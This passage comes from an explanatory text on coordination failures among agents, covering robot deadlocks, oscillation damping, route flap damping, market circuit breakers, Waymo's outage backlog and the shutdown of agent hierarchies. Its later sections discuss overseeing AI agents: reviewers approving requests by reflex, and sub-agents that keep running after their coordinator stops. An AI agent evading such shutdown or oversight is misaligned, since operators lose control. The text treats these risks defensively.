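This calculation assumes that each agent is equally likely to pick any slot, that the two agents' picks are independent, and that each new pick is independent of the earlier ones. Two copies of a program that start with the same random seed violate the second assumption and collide every time. Language models may violate the first if they choose the slots themselves. If both agents pick slot 3 with probability 70% and each of the others with 10%, they collide 52% of the time, and the chance of three collisions in a row rises to 14%. Drawing the slot with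 an ordinary random number generator, seeded differently for each agent, is safer.

Larger groups need more slots. If four agents choose among four slots, all four picks differ only 9% of the time. Many systems therefore double the number of slots after each collision. For two agents starting with four slots, this reduces the chance of three collisions in a row to 1/4 · 1/8 · 1/16 = 1/512. But an agent that has collided several times draws from a much wider range than a newcomer, so newcomers tend to go first. The unlucky agent may starve as a result.

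### Turning around each other

A small random push can free robots that have stalled face to face, but Grover and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it. The controller that caused the deadlock takes over again afterwards, so the deadlock may return. And a push can break the safety rule, because the robots are already at the minimum distance. Their own algorithm has three phases:

1. The robots drive normally until the final command is almost zero although they have not reached their goals.
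2. They circle each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places. The midpoint between them stays where it is.
3. Each robot drives to its goal using only its goal layer.

In the second phase, the direction θ of the line between the robots follows

dθ/dt = −k · (θ − β),

where β is the direction that the line should have after the swap and k is a positive constant. The remaining angle shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). With k = 1 per second, a half turn is within 5 degrees of completion after 3.6 seconds.

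Grover and colleagues prove that the deadlock does not return for two robots, and they call the proof for three a trivial extension. The distance between the robots never decreases in the third phase, so they no longer block each other. In laboratory tests, the algorithm resolved deadlocks between two and among three Khepera robots. The researchers had to stage the two-robot deadlock, because real robots rarely line up precisely enough to deadlock. The three-robot version only handles deadlocks in which every robot is at the minimum distance from both others, the only kind that occurred in the tests.

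The manoeuvre also needs space. Two robots that are 60 centimetres wide and keep their centres 1 metre apart sweep out a circle 1.6 metres across, which is too wide for most doorways. Since the third phase has no collision avoidance, the guarantee does not cover another robot that drives past.

*Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) trained robots by trial and error to choose how to pass one another, instead of using a fixed direction of rotation. The robots observe each other's positions and velocities but not each other's goals. The method expresses their choices as winding numbers, which measure how far and in which direction one robot turns around another as they pass. In simulations and with real robots, it did better than the alternatives, especially in dense and symmetrical situations.

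### Changing speed instead of direction

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of methods for doorways and similar bottlenecks, recommends prioritizing prevention over resolution. When the liveness function indicates a deadlock, LIVEPOINT and the method of Chandra and colleagues change the robots' speeds. The robots stay on their paths, but one must move at least twice as fast as the other.

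Many pairs of speeds meet this condition, and the methods look for the pair closest to the current one. If robot 1 is slightly faster, the new speeds are

v₁′ = 2s and v₂′ = s, with s = (2v₁ + v₂)/5.

Two robots travelling at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s would change their speeds to 1.16 and 0.58 m/s. If their speeds are exactly equal, two solutions are equally close. Chandra and colleagues break such ties with an auction, in which the robot with the highest bid goes first. The auction requires a central program, though they expect to need it only rarely.

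A speed change disturbs the robots much less than a random push. In a simulated doorway, both approaches avoided collisions and deadlocks, but random pushes took the robots 1.87 metres off their paths on average, compared with 0.09 metres for the speed change. Chandra and colleagues also sent two small robot cars through a real doorway at five combinations of speeds. Only the three combinations that met the factor-of-two condition worked.

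One weakness of this method is its fixed threshold. When the liveness value crosses it, the robot brakes or accelerates abruptly. Gouru, Lakkoju and Chandra (2024), in *LIVENET*, replace the threshold with a neural network that learns from example runs. If two robots' paths cross, their controller estimates how long each will take to reach the crossing point. The robot that would arrive first must stay ahead, and the other must stay behind:

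t_second − t_first ≥ 0.

The network learns how strictly to apply this rule and the safety rule in each situation. The three methods had the following results in simulations with two robots, where a failure is a collision or a deadlock:

| Method | Doorway, 50 runs | Intersection, 50 runs | Altered doorway, 28 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVEPOINT | No failures | No failures | Not tested |
| LiveNet | No failures | No failures | 25 solved |
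| Method of Chandra and colleagues | No failures | No failures | 16 solved |

The last column is the most informative, since the standard runs hardly varied. In the altered cases, Gouru and colleagues changed the robots' starting positions, headings, speeds or goals without retuning the controllers. They do not say whether LiveNet's three failures were collisions or deadlocks, a difference that matters a great deal in practice. LiveNet also needed about a tenth of the computing time at the doorway. Neither LiveNet nor LIVEPOINT has results for more than two robots or for physical robots, so it is unclear how they would handle many robots.

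### When the other agent does not cooperate

In the speed calculation above, both robots change speed. A person may not, so Chandra and colleagues have the robot make the entire change when it meets a person. If the robot is slower than the person, it slows to half the person's speed or less. If it is faster, it speeds up towards twice the person's speed, within its own limit.

A robot may be unable to drive fast enough for the guarantee to hold. Suppose a person walks at 0.9 m/s and the robot drives at 1.0 m/s, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the limit of two of the robots in the trials. The robot would need to reach 1.8 m/s, twice the person's speed, but at 1.5 m/s it is only 1.67 times as fast. Slowing down to 0.45 m/s, half the person's speed, would satisfy the condition and also seems more polite.

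In trials with a person, the robot slowed at a doorway to let the person through, and sped up at an intersection when the person hesitated. A robot using a standard navigation program bumped into the person at the doorway. These were demonstrations, and Chandra and colleagues give no success rate.

The evidence for the other two methods, LIVEPOINT and LiveNet, is weaker still. Chen and Chandra ran a comparison in which the second robot followed a fixed script, and the robots collided in all 50 runs of both scenarios. But the first robot did not use LIVEPOINT's speed rule, so the result does not show how LIVEPOINT would perform with an uncooperative partner. LiveNet predicts the other robot's path by assuming that it keeps its heading and speed, and Gouru and colleagues report no test with a robot that deliberately refuses to give way.

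Wait-die, random retry and group replanning all depend on every software agent following the rule, and an agent that never backs off always wins against agents that do. If agents belong to different owners, it is better to enforce the rule at the resource, for example in the file server, than to trust each agent to apply it.

### Steering around known deadlocks

If the same deadlock keeps recurring, a system would do better to avoid it than to break it each time. Dimmunix, which Jula, Tralamazza and colleagues presented in 2008, does this for program threads. When threads deadlock, it saves the sequences of function calls that led each thread to its lock as a signature. Whenever a thread later requests a lock, Dimmunix checks whether granting it would recreate a saved signature. If so, it makes the thread wait until granting the lock would no longer do so. The first deadlock of each kind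 still happens, and somebody may have to restart the program, but the programmers don't have to change any code.

In the hospital, the signature could be a robot with a trolley heading for the lift, a second robot in the lift heading for the bay, and a third in the bay that needs both trolleys. When the monitor detects the first two parts, it would keep any robot with a large load out of the bay. This is sometimes unnecessary, because the robot with the trolley might have reached the lift in time.

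It can also cause starvation. On a busy day the first two parts may be present almost constantly, so the robot with the large load never gets its turn. The held-back agent may also have something the others need, so they wait for it while it waits for them. An ordinary wait-for graph misses this cycle because the held-back agent is waiting for the monitor's orders, not for a resource that another agent holds.

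Dimmunix therefore adds these imposed waits to its graph as arrows and searches for cycles that include them. When it finds one, it saves the new pattern too, to avoid it in future. It can then let a held-back thread go ahead, despite the risk that the original deadlock returns.

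## Damping an oscillation

Stopping one agent can end a deadlock, but often no single agent causes an oscillation. The monitor therefore has to change how the agents react, and most ways of doing this also slow their response to real changes.

### Lowering the gain

The most direct remedy is to have every agent make smaller corrections. In the earlier model with readings one step old, the ten agents had a total gain k of 1.5, above the limit of 1. If the monitor halves every agent's gain, k falls to 0.75 and each peak is about 39% as high as the one before. Pausing five of the ten agents would damp the swings equally well, since the damping depends only on the sum of the gains.

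The cost becomes visible when something keeps pushing the system away from its target. If the error would grow by r at every step without correction, the agents hold it steady at the point where k · x = r, so they lag behind by

x = r / k.

Reducing k from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles this lag from 1.25r to 2.5r. The monitor should therefore lower the gain only as far as needed to damp the swings.

It also needs an up-to-date count of the agents. Suppose it divides a total gain of 0.75 equally among ten agents, and five more join with the same individual gain before it updates the count. The total rises to 1.125 and the swings start to grow again.

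### The effect of added delay

Making the agents wait seems equally cautious, but, as with the delayed market transactions described earlier, it can destabilise a system that was settling. Suppose the monitor holds back every correction for one more step, perhaps to check it, while the agents still issue a correction at every step. They are then acting on readings that are two steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−2).

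At the stability limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so z in the trial solution x(t) = zᵗ has length 1 and can be written as e^(iθ). Substituting this gives z² · (1 − z) = k. The left side is a positive real number for the first time at θ = 36°, where its length is

k = 2 · sin 18° ≈ 0.618.

For readings that are d steps old, the same argument gives a limit of 2 · sin(90°/(2d + 1)). This formula matches the earlier limits for current readings and readings one step old, and gives 0.445 for readings three steps old.

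In a system with k = 0.8 and readings one step old, the swings roughly halve each cycle. With the extra step, they roughly double each cycle, although the agents' gain is unchanged.

An approval step or a slow central planner can add this kind of delay. Averaging the readings to remove noise can add it too. If the agents in the model act on the average of the last three available readings, the limit on k falls from 1 to about 0.71.

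Waiting helps if each new reading already includes the effect of the last correction. In the model, the ten agents settle with their gain unchanged if they act only at every second step.

### Cooldowns, rate limits and separate thresholds

A cooldown is a minimum time between changes, while a rate limit restricts how much the agents may change at once. The table compares both remedies to halving the gain, for the ten agents and an initial error of 10. Without a remedy, the error would reach −44 by step 8.

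| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain halved | 10 | 2.5 | −5 | −6.9 | −3.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Action at every second step only | 10 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Total change of at most 2 per step | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The cooldown works best here, but it has to be long enough for the last correction to show up in the readings. If the network slows down and delays the readings, the agents will again act on old information. The agents also can't respond to a new disturbance that arrives just after a correction until the cooldown ends.

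The rate limit keeps the swings small but doesn't end them. In the table, the error ends up swinging between −2 and 2 forever, because the gain is still too high for small errors. A stricter limit would shrink these swings but make large corrections slower. Even at 2 per step, an error of 100 takes 50 steps to remove. A rate limit is therefore most useful as a backstop alongside a lower gain.

The usual remedy for agents that can only switch on or off is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for the two actions. A cooling unit with a single threshold at 22 degrees may switch every time the temperature fluctuates around that value. If it switches on at 23 degrees and off at 21, small fluctuations around 22 don't trigger it. In a hall that warms by 0.1 degrees a minute with the unit off and cools equally fast with it on, each full cycle takes 40 minutes. Hysteresis slows the oscillation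 but doesn't remove it, and it lets the hall get a degree too warm or too cold before the unit switches.

Several units with the same two thresholds will still switch together. Giving them slightly different thresholds, such as 22.6, 22.8 and 23 degrees, lets one unit start first and the others join only if the first isn't enough.

### Spreading reactions at random

Random delays, also called jitter, keep agents from all responding to a common signal at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents notice a price cut in the same second. If each waits a random time of up to a minute, about 17 of them act per second. The later ones can recheck the price and decide not to switch sellers if the seller has already raised it.

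Random delays work only if the effect of the first reactions is visible before the last agents act. If the seller takes ten minutes to adjust its price, all 1,000 agents will have switched by then and their gains add up as before. Agents wait 30 seconds on average, even those with urgent orders. Random delays can also change the order in which messages arrive, which caused trouble in the routing example below.

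### Delayed reversal in the Kubernetes autoscaler

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on groups of servers. Its autoscaler starts more copies of a program when load rises and removes some when it falls. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the official documentation, gives the rule that it applies every 15 seconds by default:

desired copies = current copies · measured load / target load, rounded up.

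Suppose ten copies have a target of 60% processor use and measured use drops to 36%. The rule recommends 10 · 36/60 = 6 copies. If the autoscaler removed four copies at once and the load returned a minute later, it would have to start four again, and users would wait while they started.

To avoid this, the autoscaler uses a stabilisation window. Before removing copies, it looks at all recommendations from the last five minutes and follows the highest one. It therefore keeps all ten copies until five minutes have passed without a recommendation above six. The autoscaler uses no such window when adding copies. By default, it can double the number of copies or add four every 15 seconds, whichever adds more.

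The window differs from the harmful delay in the model because it applies only to removing copies, and the autoscaler never cuts below what the recent load required. The drawback is idle capacity. In the example, four unneeded copies run for five minutes, and if a brief spike every four minutes again requires ten copies, the autoscaler never removes any.

New copies also take time to start, which adds another delay. Suppose four copies run at 150% of their target load, so the autoscaler starts two more. At the next check, the new copies are not ready and the old ones are still at 150%. A naive rule would now raise the total to 6 · 1.5 = 9 copies. When scaling on processor use, Kubernetes counts the unready copies as having zero load, which brings the average down to 100%, so it adds no more copies. Allowing for corrections already under way is a good remedy for delay in general, because it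 does not slow the first response.

The autoscaler also ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target. According to Kubernetes (2025), this tolerance is too coarse for large deployments, where 10% can amount to tens of copies, so engineers can now set a small tolerance for adding copies and a larger one for removing them.

Operators can also add rate limits. In one documented setting, the autoscaler may remove four copies or 10% of them per minute, whichever is more. Going from 80 copies to 10 then takes 14 cuts, one minute apart. For programs whose load fluctuates a lot, Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-853* gives an example with a ten-minute window and at most five removals per minute. After seeing server errors around scaling events, GitLab's engineers considered a window longer than five minutes in *Set stabilizationWindowSeconds for HPA*. The right window length depends on how soon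 load tends to return, so a default can only be a starting point.

### Route flap damping

A damping rule can prolong an outage if it treats normal recovery as instability. Internet routers use the BGP protocol to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach and by what path. When a faulty link repeatedly fails and recovers ("flapping"), each change spreads from router to router, and all of them have to recalculate. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) set out a remedy intended to prevent sustained oscillation without slowing down well-behaved routes.

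Each router keeps a penalty score for every route it learns from a neighbour. With the default settings that the manufacturer Cisco used at the time, a withdrawn route added 1,000 points and a changed path added 500. The score halved every 15 minutes. If it rose above 2,000, the router stopped using the route until the score had decayed to 750, which is a form of hysteresis. From a score of p, this takes

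15 · log₂(p / 750) minutes,

with a maximum of 60.

Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that a single interruption could trigger suppression. In one example, routers 1 to 5 are all connected to each other. Router 1 has the only link to a destination, and an outside router, X, can reach the destination only through router 5.

1. Router 1 loses its link and withdraws the route.
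2. Router 5 still has alternative paths through routers 2, 3 and 4. It does not yet know that they are useless, because they all end at router 1.
3. Router 5 tries three of these paths in turn and announces each to X. When none is left, it withdraws the route.
4. X has now received three path changes and a withdrawal, so its score is just under 2,500 and it suppresses the route.
5. Router 1 regains its link and announces the route again, but X ignores it.

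The link failed only once, and the burst of messages was the normal process by which routers detect that a destination is unreachable. By the formula, a score of 2,500 takes 26 minutes to decay to 750. Mao and colleagues put the delay in this example at 15 minutes or more.

They then simulated larger groups, with the destination returning 500 seconds after it had disappeared. Without damping, every outside router could use the route again within 30 seconds. With damping, the delay grew with the size of the group and reached about 60 minutes. On a small piece of the real Internet's layout, the results over 50 runs were milder:

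| Setting | Runs with suppression | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 0 | 1.7 s |
| Damping, 30 seconds between announcements | 11 | 243 s |
| Damping, 5 seconds between announcements | 26 | 558 s |

The last two rows show the benefit of a cooldown. Routers normally wait 30 seconds before sending a neighbour another announcement about the same route, so they never announce many of the paths they try and reject in the meantime. With a wait of only five seconds, they announce more of these paths and the penalties rise. Random variation in message delays changed the order of messages and so could trigger suppression among as few as three routers, which is the opposite of the effect jitter should have.

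The simulations do not measure how often this happened in practice. In one day of real routing messages from each of two archives, Mao and colleagues found 8,533 and 6,828 sequences that could have triggered suppression, but they could not tell how many did. A network operator's post to a mailing list, *Route Flap Damping* (2002), reports severe cases in July of that year, so the effect also occurred in real networks.

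Mao and colleagues also proposed a fix. Routers looking for a replacement path go from better paths to worse ones, whereas a flapping link makes routes alternately better and worse. Their selective version therefore adds a penalty only when the direction changes. In the simulations, it removed the false suppression while still suppressing a link that really was flapping within eight additional messages. The same test would suit other monitors, since an agent that changes its output five times in one direction may be approaching its target.

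Operators ended up with a simpler change, a higher suppression threshold. In 2006 RIPE, a forum of network operators, advised against damping altogether. In 2014 the Internet standards document RFC 7196 recommended it again, with a threshold of at least 6,000 points, or 12,000 for cautious operators. The single failure described above adds up to 2,500 points, well below both. But damping now takes longer to suppress routes that really are unstable. If we count only the 1,000 points for each withdrawal, a route that fails once a minute reaches 6,000 points at its seventh failure, whereas it reached the old threshold at its third. A route that fails every four minutes never reaches 6,000, because its score decays too much between failures.

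### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, shortly after its operators had damped two oscillations. The grid was run by automatic controllers and human operators, not AI agents, but the case is relevant here because damping the swings in one quantity raised another. The damping was only one of several factors. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. According to the panel's summary slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the blackout had no single root cause.

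According to the panel's earlier factual report, as cited in Modern Power Systems (2025), the first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and the second from 12:19 to 12:22. The first mainly affected Spain and Portugal and had a frequency of 0.63 Hz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The second had a frequency of about 0.2 Hz and was one of the continental grid's natural swings. In its final report, the panel describes the first as a forced oscillation caused by a converter, a device that electronically controls the flow of power, as *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had concluded in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that both oscillations were forced, possibly by a fault in a generating plant.

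The operators reduced exports from Spain to France and connected additional power lines within Spain. They also switched a direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The link then no longer responded to the swings, so its gain was effectively zero.

The swings died out. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) report that 11 lines were switched in and that the estimated damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. At 6%, each peak is 69% as high as the one before. If a converter was driving the first oscillation, part of the apparent improvement in its damping may simply mean that the converter stopped.

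However, the measures also raised the voltage. A long power line produces reactive power, which raises voltage, but it also consumes some when current flows through it. Connecting more lines produced more reactive power, and cutting exports reduced the current, so the lines consumed less of it. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had to switch the rest by hand.

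Even so, the panel found that the voltage was still within the operational range after the damping. At 12:32:00 it was below 420 kilovolts, and Spain allowed up to 435. The collapse then took less than two minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
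| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The installation at Granada had been absorbing reactive power too, so its disconnection pushed the voltage up further and brought other plants closer to disconnecting. This process reinforced itself in one direction, so the operators had no oscillation to damp.

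Several other weaknesses made it possible. The panel found that conventional generators did not control the voltage effectively and that many plants' protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026), generators could also disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, at or just above the top of Spain's normal range. Albustami and Taha add that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only automatic voltage control could have helped.

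Leaving the oscillations alone would also have been dangerous. Before the blackout in the western United States on 10 August 1996, swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in roughly 70 seconds. Two line failures had earlier reduced the damping ratio from about 8% to 2%. Since then, several grid operators have had procedures for connecting lines when oscillations become a problem, much like the action taken in Spain.

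Some lines contribute much more to damping than others. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues took a model of the 1996 grid with a damping ratio of 4.8% and disconnected each of the three lines between California and Oregon in turn. Losing either of two lines reduced the ratio to about 2%, but losing the third reduced it to −4.1%, and swings grow when the ratio is negative. Operators who know which lines contribute most to damping may need to connect fewer lines, which would raise the voltage less.

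They could also check the voltage before acting. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates whether a planned switching action or a possible failure would raise the voltage at any plant enough to disconnect it before the available controls can respond. If so, the method looks for the cheapest fast correction. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the period it covered. A monitor for software agents could make a similar check before changing gains or delays, estimating the effect on queues, costs and spare capacity as well as on the oscillation.

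## Pausing, halting and calling a human

When a monitor has no targeted remedy, or cannot identify the problem in time, it can still slow the whole system, pause it, shut it down or ask a person to decide. These measures need little diagnosis, but they help only if the system ends up in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm.

### Which stops are safe

Slowed agents keep working at a lower rate. Paused agents stop but keep their memory and any resources they hold, so they can resume later. A shutdown ends the agents' programs, and they lose any unsaved work. Asking a person does not itself change what the agents are doing, so its safety depends on what they do until the answer arrives.

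| Measure | Warehouse robot | Driverless car in traffic | Agent editing a shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Deliveries arrive late | Usually safe in town, dangerous on a motorway | Keeps records locked for longer |
| Pause | Usually harmless, unless it blocks a door | Blocks a lane or a junction | Keeps records locked until it resumes |
| Shut down | As for a pause, but somebody may have to push it away | As for a pause, but harder to move | Frees the records, but may leave a change half done |
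| Ask a person | Harmless if it can wait where it is | Safe once it has parked | Safe if it asks before locking anything |

A car can reach a safe state only by driving there, so a monitor that immediately cuts the motor makes things worse. Stopping many cars can also be harder than stopping one, because several hundred taxis may not find enough parking spaces.

Like the waits that Dimmunix imposes, a pause can cause a deadlock. For example, this happens if the monitor pauses Ben in the lift until Ada has cleared the corridor, but Ada needs the lift to do that.

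### A five-second pause in the flash crash

Exchanges have paused trading automatically for decades, and they timestamp their records to fractions of a second. The evidence on automatic pauses is therefore better so far for markets than for robots or AI agents.

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell steeply. Duffy, chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the fall to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Some traders had placed stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price drops to a set level. At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, the E-mini stood just under 1,070 points. A burst of selling took it to 1,062, where a stop order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,058.25. That triggered another 150-contract stop order at 1,059, which pushed the price to 1,056.

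CME's software pauses trading when stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant by more than 6 points. It paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During that time it matched no orders, but traders could still change and cancel orders and enter new ones, except orders to trade at any price. The pause interrupted the chain of forced sales and let buyers respond. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

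SEC and CFTC (2010), the two US market regulators, also say the rebound began at the pause. In their later report, which Drum (2010) quotes, they found that selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew during those five seconds. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, but it has an interest in praising its own safeguard. In his timeline, Duffy mentions renewed buying just before the pause, so the price might have started rising without it.

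The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling for minutes. Duffy adds that the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading, which diverted orders to venues with fewer buyers and made some of the falls worse. A monitor that slows one of several interchangeable servers could likewise divert work to the others. The pause also did not stop the large automatic sell program that regulators linked to the crash. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

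### China's halts and the magnet effect

A longer halt worked out badly in China. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index halted the whole market for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed it for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the index hit these thresholds:

| Date | Down 5% | Trading resumes | Down 7% |
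|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The market lost more than 10% in four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

Many commentators blamed the rule itself. Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. To test for it, Jian and colleagues estimated how the probability of a sudden price jump depends on d, the distance left to the threshold. In simplified form, their model is

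P(jump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·d))).

A magnet effect implies a negative b, meaning that jumps become more likely as d shrinks. They found a negative b, even after allowing for volatility and for how easily traders could find a counterparty. In a control period without the rule, which also included a large price movement, distance made no significant difference. The effect appeared only in the jumps, since neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further price fall rose near the threshold. The sample is also small, with two crashes in four days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the magnet effect from a model of investor behaviour and reports supporting data. In that model, a halt can still leave investors better off overall if it mainly restrains irrational speculation.

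The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days and triggered a 15-minute halt each time. A 13% fall would have triggered another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall would have stopped trading for the rest of the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) notes that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March and then reversed before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell by 12.18% but did not reach 13%. The group found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13% and drew no conclusion about 20%, which the market never approached.

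The group was made up of the exchanges and the industry regulator FINRA, with advisers from trading firms, so its members were judging their own rules. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so anyone who wanted to rush had little time to do it, at least in the shares themselves.

Independent price data don't settle the matter either. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but markets also reach a threshold because prices are falling steeply. Trading behaviour is more informative. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, research from the exchanges' own federation, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine halts in six countries that month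 and, in most cases, found less trading and a more stable market in the run-up.

The design of the halts may explain much of the disagreement. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The first US market-wide halts, on 27 October 1997, had a similar design. A 4.5% fall stopped trading for 30 minutes. Trading then resumed for 24 minutes, until the total fall reached about 7% and the market closed for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the low, closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. Exchanges then moved the thresholds much further apart. A trader loses little by waiting 15 minutes but may lose a lot by waiting overnight, so the urge to sell first is probably strongest before a long halt.

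The same could happen among software agents. If a monitor pauses all agents once they have spent 90% of a shared budget, an agent that can read the balance has a reason to spend early. Short pauses weaken that incentive. A different trigger may help too. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, halts have fewer side effects when they depend on how violently the price moves instead of on a fixed price level.

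### When Waymo's cars all needed an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may request a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

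*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. One passenger's car stopped in front of a busy intersection, a minute from his destination. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home. The support line was also overloaded, so the outage had overwhelmed two channels to human staff at once.

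Waymo then paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is much better for a taxi to wait at the kerb than at a junction. Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the outage. It does not publish how many requests there were, how long the delays lasted or how many cars got stuck, so outsiders cannot check how much its cars contributed.

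The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. A small team can serve a large fleet if each car needs help once a day at a random moment, but it is far too small when a common cause, such as a power cut, prompts hundreds of cars to request help within minutes. To address this, Waymo is giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

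### How fast a review queue grows

Waymo gives no queue figures, but an invented example shows how quickly such a backlog builds up. Suppose 90 requests arrive per hour and the reviewers can answer 60. With arrival rate λ and capacity μ, a request that arrives after t hours has to wait

W(t) = (λ − μ) · t / μ.

After two hours, 60 requests are in the queue, and a new one waits an hour. If arrivals then fall to 45 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 15 an hour and takes four hours to clear. An answer this late may also be wrong, because the junction has changed since the reviewer's picture was taken.

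Waiting times grow even before the reviewers reach their limit. If requests arrive at random and take a varying time to answer, a standard formula puts the average time from request to answer at 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the rate at which reviewers can answer requests and λ is the rate at which requests arrive. If reviewers need one minute per request on average, that is 2 minutes at 30 requests an hour, 10 minutes at 54, and 20 minutes at 57. A team with just enough staff for the average hour will therefore often answer late.

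The queue may also look shorter than it should. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approval requests start to trust the machine too much and eventually approve by reflex, which clears the backlog but removes the oversight. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, based on the risk of the decisions, and tracking how long requests wait and how much time reviewers spend on them. Organisations can also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

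When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues propose slowing the agents down, pausing those with low priority, or adding reviewers. They also propose sorting requests by risk, so that automatic rules handle actions that are harmless and easy to reverse. If sorting removes 40 of the 90 requests in the example, the reviewers get 50 an hour, and the average response time falls to six minutes. Sorting helps less when all the requests are alike, as those from cars at dark junctions may have been.

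Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or roll back its actions. Otherwise they can approve a plan but can't do much about one that goes wrong. Every request to a reviewer should have a deadline and a default action for when nobody answers. For example, a car could pull over after two minutes, and a software agent could cancel the payment it wanted approved. The default should never be to go ahead with something irreversible.

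### Stopping a coordinator and everything it started

Shutting down a group of software agents is harder than it looks, because agents can launch other agents. Suppose a coordinator launches three sub-agents, each of those launches three more, and this continues for four levels. The coordinator then has

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

agents below it. Stopping the coordinator ends one program. The sub-agents are separate programs, perhaps on other computers, with their own instructions and access rights. Unless something tells them to stop, they go on editing files and placing orders, and report to a coordinator that no longer exists. If only the coordinator had a list of them, the operator may not even know that they are running.

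Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the order to stop passes from each agent to the agents it launched. One way to do this is as follows:

1. The monitor blocks all new launches. Otherwise, an agent could start another one just after passing on the order.
2. The coordinator sends the order to its sub-agents, and they pass it down.
3. Each agent finishes or reverses its current action, waits until its own sub-agents have confirmed that they have stopped, and then stops.
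4. The monitor checks the confirmations against a list kept outside the coordinator and ends any agent that is still running.

A coordinator that has crashed cannot send the order. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest limiting agents' lifespan, number and use of computing resources. Suppose each agent can run for 10 minutes unless the agent that launched it renews its permission. When the coordinator crashes, the agents directly below it may run for up to another 10 minutes and keep renewing the permission of those below them, so the lowest level in the example could run for up to 40 minutes. A single deadline that only the coordinator can extend would stop all four levels within 10 minutes.

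### Restarting without a second failure

A system can stay overloaded long after the original fault has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it metastable failure. Agents that all retry often cause it.

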